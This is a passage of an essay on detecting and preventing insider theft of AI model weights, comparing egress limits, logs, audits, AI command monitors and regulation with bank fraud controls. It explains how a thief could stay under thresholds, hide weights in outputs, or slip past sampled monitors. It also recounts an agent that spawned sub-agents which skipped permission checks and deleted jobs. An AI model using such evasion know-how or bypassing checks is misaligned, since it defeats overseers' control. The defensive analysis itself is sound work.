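The benefit of an AI check depends on how carefully the approver works after it. Suppose she misses one false request in ten when she works alone, and an AI agent that screens requests first misses one in five. If she stays just as careful with the requests the agent passes, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 2 per cent. If she relaxes because the agent has already looked, and misses half of the false requests that reach her, together they miss 10 per cent, the same as she missed alone. One way to avoid this is to show her the agent's findings only after she has recorded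 her own decision.

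## Detecting an unauthorised copy

An engineer might copy model weights without asking anyone, or an approver might agree to a false request. Banks handle such failures mainly through detective controls, which transfer to model weights less well than banks' other controls do.

### A hidden trade needs upkeep

Weber, the imaginary futures trader, would have had to hide his 400 unrecorded contracts every day, because any new statement or margin call could expose him. At Société Générale, Kerviel averaged more than one fictitious trade per working day, and control staff could have questioned any of them.

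Someone who copies a file has no such work to do afterwards, and can carry on with his normal job or resign. The developer may find out only if the copy appears in public, and a thief who wants to use the model privately has good reason to prevent that.

Late discovery is also less useful, because the developer probably cannot recover the copy and the thief can run it cheaply. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a US cent per 750 words or so, while training GPT-4, a leading model at the time, had reportedly cost $78 million.

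To prevent the loss, a detective control has to work before the copy is complete. The five bank frauds lasted between 20 months and 11 years, but a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in about an hour.

### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1,250 megabytes a second and can copy the model in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the copy takes about 23 days.

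| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 7.6 months |

A reviewer who compares records every morning would be too late at the two fastest speeds but would have many chances to catch the copying at the two slowest. The thief can round each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes and cuts the 23 days to about six.

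The contractors who misused a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, according to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a similar flaw had exposed the 2-terabyte file, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second would have copied about 60 per cent of it in that time. At 10 megabytes a second, the thief would have finished on the third day.

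### Limiting the outflow

An egress limit caps outgoing data, which restricts the loss of weights much as a position limit restricts trading losses. If the order system rejects Weber's order for a fifty-first contract, he cannot lose more than €500 for each point the index falls, however well he lies to the back office. An egress limit likewise applies even if the security team has noticed nothing.

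A developer that stops an unauthorised copy partway through is better off than a bank that discovers a losing position halfway. The bank has already lost half the money, but a thief with 60 per cent of a model's weights probably cannot run the model.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies AI safety. Greenblatt's argument starts from the fact that model weights are far larger than most secrets. An egress limit would not protect a password, which is small enough to leave through almost any connection in an instant.

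He suggested running the outgoing cable past several independent meters, some of them made by unusual processes so that one hidden flaw could not affect them all. The cable should be physically incapable of carrying the whole model quickly. The developer could also regularly reorder the weights without changing the model's answers. Pieces that a thief copied in different weeks would then take extra work to fit together.

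*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, makes the limit compulsory. It calls for hardware that enforces the limit, continuous accounting of the bandwidth used, and regular tests in which someone tries to get data out. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. Lind, the imaginary engineer who needed to send a 1-terabyte model to a new data centre, would wait 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, so a courier would be quicker.

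The courier would carry a complete copy, however, and the developer would have to send the decryption key separately. Carrying a drive out of the building, which a network meter would not detect, is also the main route Greenblatt expected to remain open to thieves. He proposed a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and groups of five who watch each other while they work.

The limit also has to apply to the combined output of all sites. If ten data centres hold the model and each may send out 1 megabyte a second, a thief with access to all ten could copy it in 2.3 days.

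### Where the limit meets the customers

A developer cannot set the limit below the amount of data its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post by a researcher working on this problem, roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 terabyte of text a day. A limit at that level would let a thief take the 2-terabyte model in two days.

The thief could not use the whole allowance, because customers would stop receiving answers and complain. But the developer has to set the allowance above normal traffic to leave room for busy periods. If it is 25 per cent above, the thief can take 250 gigabytes a day without interrupting customers' answers, and finish in eight days.

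The developer can tighten the limit by compressing the text. It keeps a copy of a small model, whose loss it could accept, on each side of the boundary. The small model predicts each word of an answer, and the server sends only enough data to correct the predictions. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this idea in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The table applies the compression reported in the post to 1 terabyte of text a day, on the assumption that the thief takes the entire allowance.

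| What the developer does to outgoing text | Size compared with the original | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2 days |
| Compresses it with a small general model | 18% | 11 days |
| Compresses it with small models adapted to each topic | 9% | 22 days |
| Has the large model shorten its answers first, then compresses them | 3% | 67 days |

The last figure is not strictly comparable with the two above it, because it comes from maths and coding problems and they come from chatbot conversations. The researchers also tried a more extreme method, in which the small model asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions and the large one sends out only its ten answers. This closed between 23 and 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and between 7 and 38 per cent on harder ones. The method is still too unreliable to offer to customers.

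All of this depends on how much a model is used. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and say a developer needs other controls if they are not. The assumption may well be wrong for a popular commercial model. It is most likely to hold for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because their work can often stay inside the protected network.

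Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to defeat a data centre's physical security. He thought there was about a 60 per cent chance of the weaker claim, that limits and compression would be a useful line of defence. That claim seems easier to accept, because even an eight-day delay is long enough for a daily check to work.

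### What developers have said

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data leaves its systems. According to its *Activating ASL3 protections*, unusual bandwidth use can reveal an attempted theft, and security systems can then block the traffic. The company expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief who had otherwise taken over its systems would struggle to complete the theft before someone noticed. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn where its data was going, which is useful for any later reconciliation.

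In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said the limits made theft of its "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither description gives a speed, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the first table applies. The limits were still on Anthropic's list of ten main controls in August. But the company had blacked out caveats on six of the ten, and rud.is notes that Anthropic did not say which six.

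OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a policy under which research systems may send data only to destinations on an approved list. This controls where data goes rather than how much leaves, and a thief who gained control of an approved destination would get round it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had added restricted network access, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring during the development of its Astra model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

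### Reconciling approvals with data flows

An egress limit also gives the developer a second record of transfers, which it would otherwise lack. The meter on the cable measures how much data left, independently of what the people who requested and carried out the transfers wrote down, so the developer can compare the two. If the approvals for a week allow three copies of 2 terabytes each and the meter shows 6.4 terabytes on that route, the unexplained 0.4 terabytes is a break.

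The meter is weaker evidence than a clearing firm's statement because it belongs to the developer. It should at least belong to a team that cannot approve or carry out transfers.

A second problem is that the reviewer will want to ignore small differences. Suppose she investigates only when the daily outflow differs from the expected terabyte by more than 1 per cent. A thief who knows this can take just under 10 gigabytes a day and complete the copy in a little over 200 days. Klein did much the same at Macquarie after asking what the threshold was. A running total of the differences would expose the thief much sooner, because after a month it would show almost 300 unexplained gigabytes.

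*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a stricter rule, under which every message leaving a server that answers customers must match an incoming request. A compromised server could then not start a transfer on its own. A thief could still send requests himself, so the developer also needs to know who its users are.

The thief might instead hide pieces of the weights in answers to ordinary users, for example by altering their wording. A reader of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considered a leak of 128 bytes per conversation. At a billion conversations a month, 2 terabytes would leak in about 16 months.

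To catch this, a separate computer can repeat some of the calculations and check whether the model would have given those answers. The online discussion *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* quotes a result that such checks reduce what a thief could hide to about 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. If the model produced a terabyte of answers a day, a thief could hide roughly 5 gigabytes a day, and copying the model would take more than a year.

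The false-alarm rate was about 0.01 per cent. If that rate applied to each answer, a service that gave 100 million answers a day would have 10,000 false alarms daily. The developer would have to look for repeated alarms from one server or customer, and treat single alarms as noise.

None of this stops someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. According to rud.is, Anthropic considers that about 10,000 transcripts may be enough for such an attack to succeed. At an assumed 20 kilobytes each, they total 200 megabytes, which is far too little for an egress limit to stop.

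### Logs and inventories

A log that the executor cannot alter is most useful once something else has raised an alarm, because it identifies the account, the file and the time. It can also prompt an investigation by itself if a copy starts without a matching approval. But a system that has stopped logging looks the same as one where nothing has happened.

Anthropic discovered a gap of this kind in 2026. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic could still search the transcripts it had kept, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

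UBS's report on deferred trades had also failed without anyone noticing. An AI developer can guard against a similar failure in its logging by making a harmless test copy every day and checking that it appears in the log. Switching off logging for a system that holds weights should also require a colleague's approval.

An inventory lists every authorised copy and its location, and the developer regularly searches its storage for any others. Its inspectors are looking for unauthorised files, whereas inspectors at Daiwa should have been looking for missing securities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends finding and correcting improper storage, among other protections.

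Such a search could find a checkpoint a researcher left on an open server, or a file a thief has moved somewhere convenient before sending it out. A fingerprint of the original would not identify an encrypted or divided copy, so the searchers should also ask the owners of very large unexplained files what they are. The search has to include cloud partners' storage. It cannot find a copy on a stranger's computer, which is the copy that matters most, but it reduces the number of places where someone could take a copy.

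### Odd requests and compulsory leave

A review of cancelled, refused and emergency requests can catch a thief who fails before he succeeds. Suppose again that an honest approver passes one false request in ten and the thief keeps trying. If each refusal leads to an inquiry with a 30 per cent chance of exposing him, he succeeds before he is caught with probability:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27 per cent

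An inquiry that exposes him half the time reduces this to 18 per cent. The review cannot help if the first request succeeds.

Emergency requests are more dangerous because the developer has decided in advance to let people act quickly. A next-day review of an emergency copy comes many hours after a 27-minute transfer has finished. The emergency procedure should therefore keep the egress limit in place, since restarting a service inside the data centre does not require weights to leave the building.

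Compulsory leave loses most of its value, because a finished copy needs no attention and its owner can safely go on holiday.

Compulsory leave might still interrupt a slow theft. If a thief is taking 10 gigabytes a day, the colleague who covers for him may question a program that runs every night or a permission he never gave up. The developer would have to suspend the thief's access and his automated jobs, since a program can keep copying while he is away. Even then, he could start on the day he returned and have more than 11 months before his next compulsory leave, enough for a 200-day copy.

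### An AI reviewer for every command

Most of these controls monitor files and cables. Another approach is to monitor what employees do, but doing this thoroughly has usually taken too much labour. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that capable AI could make thorough monitoring practical.

In this proposal, an AI model checks each command an employee enters, along with its context, before the computer runs it. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts someone else at the company. If it looks slightly suspicious, the AI lets it run and flags it for later review without telling the employee. This resembles having a second person approve every action, which no company would pay for if that person were human. Because the AI can block a command before it runs, it also avoids the main weakness of detective controls.

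The post also suggests that employees could give up some permissions altogether. An administrator would describe a task in plain English and an AI would carry it out. A theft is harder to hide in a plain request than in a cleverly written command, but the AI would then hold the permissions taken from the administrator. The argument assumes that the AI is not working against the developer. Even on that assumption, the author was "very unsure" how much these methods would reduce risk overall.

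False alarms are the most immediate difficulty. If 500 employees each enter 200 commands a day and the AI wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce 100 false alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, these would occupy about three people full time. If there is one real attempt a year, investigators will clear around 25,000 innocent commands for each real attempt and will get used to accepting employees' explanations.

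Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI coding agents suggests the scale of the problem, although it covers commands written by agents, not by staff. In February 2026, a supervising model flagged about 10,000 items a week, a second model removed common false alarms, and a third summarised what remained. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the supervising model caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks, and did better on three smaller sets. Anthropic had not tested the false-alarm filter. If it discarded a fifth of the attacks flagged, the combined detection rate would fall to 73 per cent.

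Sampling reduces detection further. rud.is reports that by August, Anthropic's monitors covered all of some kinds of agent traffic but only 0.2 per cent of another. If a monitor samples each action independently at that rate, it has an 18 per cent chance of examining at least one action in a theft spread over 100 actions, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of examining a theft that takes a single action. Sampling is therefore much better suited to detecting the long frauds that banks suffer than to detecting the copying of weights.

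Complete coverage raises privacy concerns, because a record of everything employees type will include personal messages and complaints about their managers, and may include customers' data. A small minority of Anthropic's staff had opted out of having their coding agents monitored, for example because they worked with user data that needed stronger protection. A developer can avoid much of this problem by reviewing only the systems that can reach weights. If 20 people can make copies, as RAND recommends at level 3, the earlier assumptions give four false alarms a day instead of 100, which is few enough for an investigator to treat each one seriously.

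An AI reviewer might also believe a false explanation. Anthropic found that human review of its agents' commands seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command was harmless. An AI does not get bored, but carefully written text can mislead it. Redwood Research suggests not showing the AI any text that the suspect wrote. An AI investigating a strange transfer could work from the network records without reading the engineer's explanation.

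The post also argues that an insider has little chance to practise, because the company can dismiss him after his first trick, even if his hundredth would have worked. Outside hackers, by contrast, can keep trying. The company loses this advantage over the insider if investigators accept his explanations, as control staff at UBS accepted Adoboli's.

The AI can review only what it sees, however good its judgment. In one incident in Anthropic's August report, an employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. People noticed the agents only because the jobs were gone. If an agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have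 been missing to alert them.

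## Independent checks and outside inspection at AI developers

An AI developer that adopted every control described so far would still own all of them, including the meter on the cable and the log of transfers. Its managers could overrule an approver or leave a faulty log unrepaired. Banks have three protections against this: control staff who do not report to the people they check, internal auditors who report to the board, and a supervisor who can inspect and fine the bank. AI developers have built or promised parts of each.

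### Three lines of defence at an AI developer

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described how an AI company could copy the banks' arrangement. The managers who lead research and products form the first line and are responsible for the risks of what they build. A risk team and the legal and compliance department form the second line. Internal audit forms the third and reports to the board of directors.

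Lind, the imaginary engineer who needed a copy of a model in a new data centre, works in the first line. The security staff who approve and review her request would fit best in the second. Both lines answer to the chief executive, who could order the copy and tell the reviewer to let it pass. Schuett proposes that the chief risk officer, who belongs to the second line, also report to the board's risk committee, but the officer would still work for the chief executive. The auditors would be independent of management.

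Schuett advised against giving second-line duties to a developer's technical safety or ethics teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. The same caution applies to a security team that sees its job as helping researchers work faster, much as operations staff at UBS saw their job as serving traders.

In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96 per cent of those at financial institutions said their institutions had adopted the three lines model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, later updated), Schuett found no public sign as of 2024 that leading AI developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though he allowed that they might have had equivalents under other names.

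### What an internal auditor could test

A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. For example, a security chief might report that no one person acting alone can copy a model, and the auditors would check whether this is true.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists weight protection among the subjects for an internal audit, along with access controls, logs and incident response. It separates these from audits of the model itself, which test for dangerous abilities and check whether the safeguards on its answers work. Those safeguards don't make the weights harder to copy, so a developer could do well in all the tests that outsiders run on its models even if any of its engineers could steal the weights.

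The auditors' conclusions depend on the quality of their evidence. Gomez and colleagues distinguish several kinds, from organisation charts and policies, through internal reports, interviews and incident records, to the logs and systems themselves. The bank cases show the danger of relying on documents alone. Daiwa's managers stated in writing that duties had been separated when they had not, and UBS's auditors closed issues without testing whether the solution worked.

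Reading a sample of transfer records isn't enough either. Suppose a developer makes 300 full copies in a year and one of them is unauthorised. An auditor who examines 30 records at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking the unauthorised copy, and no chance if the thief kept it out of the records. A more useful test would be to give an engineer with Lind's permissions a harmless file the size of a model and ask her to get it out of the building without approval.

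That test also doesn't require the auditor to handle any weights. Gomez and colleagues point out that access to technical information makes an audit better but increases the risk of a leak. They suggest tiers of access, closed rooms for sensitive material, and permissions that expire.

They also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between one annual audit and the next. Access rules and logging change more slowly, so an annual review of their design might be enough if the auditors also repeated the copying test whenever the developer moved a model to new systems.

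Schuett suggested that the auditors also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who sees an executive bypass the approval system needs to tell someone who does not work for that executive. Tips also expose more frauds than audits do.

He also acknowledged that audits can delay a release by weeks or months, that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary skills in auditing computer security to transfer well to auditing the security of weights, so the shortage should be a smaller problem there than in auditing the models themselves.

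### The banks that had all three lines

Société Générale and UBS lost billions despite having risk departments and internal auditors. Critics of the three lines model, whose arguments Schuett reviewed in 2022, say that second-line staff are too close to the people making the money, lack the skills to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. Extra layers can also create a false sense of security. UBS showed signs of all these problems.

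Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. He treated past scandals as only weak evidence against the model, since the firms involved may have implemented it badly. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though perceptions are weaker evidence than recorded losses.

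This reply is fair, but it can excuse any failure. The bank cases support a narrower conclusion, that auditors often found the fault but could not get it fixed. Barings' auditors identified Leeson's double role six months before the collapse, but he kept both roles. UBS's auditors noticed that reports were not reaching supervisors, but rated the issue too low for the board's committees to hear about it.

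A developer could avoid the second problem with a simple rule, such as sending the board every finding that one person could copy a model alone, however auditors rate it. The first problem is harder because the board may also prefer to keep releasing models, which is the main reason to want someone outside the company who can insist on a fix.

### Rules that reach the weights

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, as the chairs who led its drafting explain in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers that sign promise to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access at an acceptable level until they publish a model's weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

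According to ASIS International, an association of security managers, developers must run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain that access. Developers must also train staff to recognise insider threats, restrict entry to data centres, and regularly inspect them for unauthorised people or devices. These inspections could catch a thief using a portable drive, which a network meter would miss.

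Background checks make it less likely that an employee is willing to steal, but they don't stop an employee who is willing from acting alone. In the earlier example of 100 employees who could each move money, a check that halved the number of willing thieves would reduce the annual risk from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Dividing the authority between requesters and perfectly vigilant approvers reduced it from 9.5 to 0.24 per cent.

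CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety and security chapter went far beyond industry practice. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must also assign someone to assure the board that their risk management is adequate. An internal audit department would meet this requirement, but companies can choose another arrangement.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks". A separate set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

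In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The security questions probably cover who can copy weights, since "human" risks presumably include dishonest employees.

The Commission can fine a developer for misleading answers, or carry out its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. It can also fine a company for inadequate security, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million.

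The Commission's other powers are less useful against theft. It is building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But testing how a model behaves does not show who can copy it, and a recall cannot remove a stolen copy from someone else's server.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers the risk more explicitly. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's published safety framework must address the security of unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must also describe how the developer makes sure it follows its own procedures.

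The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives transparency as its purpose in its findings, and it largely lets developers choose their controls. Developers can also omit details from their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This exception is sensible, but a reader of a published framework may be unable to tell whether two people must approve each copy of the model weights or one person can approve many copies.

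An independent audit could answer that question without publishing the details. California took up AI audits in its 2026 legislation, and Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. These audits will help control the movement of weights only if the auditors test the controls, since an auditor who merely confirmed that a written procedure existed would have passed Daiwa.

New York's RAISE Act is more general. The version the state legislature passed required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). That requirement probably covers model weights, but a court would have to decide whether letting one engineer copy them alone is reasonable. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

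The White House accord of September 2026 resembles the banks' structure most closely. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company runs its own controls, has an internal team check them, and brings in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

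On paper this would answer much of Schuett's 2024 complaint. But the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a standard test, so a company can choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The controls it lists also concern what models do, such as whether they help with chemical weapons or hack into systems. They would cover a model that broke out of its developer's network, but might not cover an engineer who copied the model onto a drive. A company could keep its promises without ever checking how many of its engineers can make such a copy.

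### Evaluators and bank examiners

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI developers, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, laptops, office space and access to internal systems. The company compared this to the way regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

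In the comparison below, the details about METR come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the details about funding come from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | The supervisor |
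| Access | For METR, about the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | The bank's records, systems and staff, by law |
| Powers | To report and criticise | To demand corrections, with fines and closure as a last resort |
| Who pays | Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, while non-profits in planned pilots would use their own money | Often the banks, through compulsory fees |
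| Publication | METR publishes its own findings, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | Findings are normally confidential, but formal penalties are usually public |

Banks also pay for their own inspections, but this is less of a problem because a bank cannot replace its examiners or withhold the fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that outside inspectors should have no other significant business with the AI developer they inspect. This concern is reasonable, since an evaluator that hopes to keep a large customer has a reason to be lenient. Accenture, for example, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

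METR depends on publicity because it has no power to order changes. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but evaluators at the lowest of the company's three planned tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need its permission to publish.

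METR publicly criticised part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviewers said that this part did not adequately support its conclusion and objected, among other things, to the size and framing of a staff survey. A bank examiner with a similar criticism would usually deliver it in private, but could require the bank to respond.

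Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He may be right about the company as a whole, but six people are enough for a narrow test, such as checking who can copy the weights.

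METR's remit of "risks, incidents and practices" could include such a test, but Anthropic did not promise one in its announcement. The evaluators would not need read access to the weights. If they had it and could use it without a second person, they would add six people to the insider risk.

Bank examination is an imperfect standard, because examiners can miss problems and supervisors can discourage them from using their legal powers. Federal Reserve examiners missed clues at Daiwa, and US regulators paused some cybersecurity examinations in May 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the industry. People familiar with the decision said examiners were still working with the banks, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop new policies that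 make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Binding rules or voluntary ones

Schuett argued that society should not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily, because they would be assessing their own work. A developer can also change its own commitments, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in February 2026. If strict controls slow a company down, it will worry about rivals that skip them, and a law that applied to every developer would help prevent rivals from doing so. Even the signatories of the White House accord accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

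Binding rules could become outdated quickly. A law that set an egress limit of 1 megabyte a second might be too loose within a few years if developers learned to shrink their models, or unworkable if customers needed more data. A rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights could become a formality once AI agents handled requests for both of them.

This objection is much stronger against detailed technical limits than against rules about who may decide. Gomez and colleagues expect an audit of a model to go out of date fastest and an audit of decision rights to last longest. The principle that nobody should both carry out a transaction and control the checks on it has lasted since banks used paper tickets, and it would probably still apply after several generations of AI models.

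Legislators can also put the duty in law and leave the details to guidance. Schuett notes that other industries often treat internal audit this way, and banking supervisors have revised their guidance on controls without waiting for new laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants US agencies to have similar authority to set formal standards and hold developers to them. The group criticises SB 53 because California's lawmakers recognised that the law might become outdated but only required an agency to report on it each year.

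The other objection is that inspection exposes secrets. A thief would benefit from knowing which transfers nobody investigates, as Klein did at Macquarie after asking for the threshold. A regulator that collected every developer's network plans would also be an attractive target for spies.

Bank regulators also have to protect the sensitive information they examine. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 US agencies said they would restrict how they send and store their most sensitive examination material, partly by reviewing it at the bank. They also set a 72-hour deadline for telling a bank if its data had been compromised. An inspector of AI developers could likewise watch a copying test on site and take away only the result. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for a developer to refuse inspection, though it is a good reason to limit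 what the developer publishes.

Finding inspectors who know what to ask is a harder problem for binding rules. Control staff at UBS had the authority to question Adoboli but understood too little about his trading to question him well. Few people know both how auditors work and how engineers move model weights, and developers can pay them much more than a government agency can. Inspectors hired under a new law could easily end up accepting whatever explanation the engineers give them.
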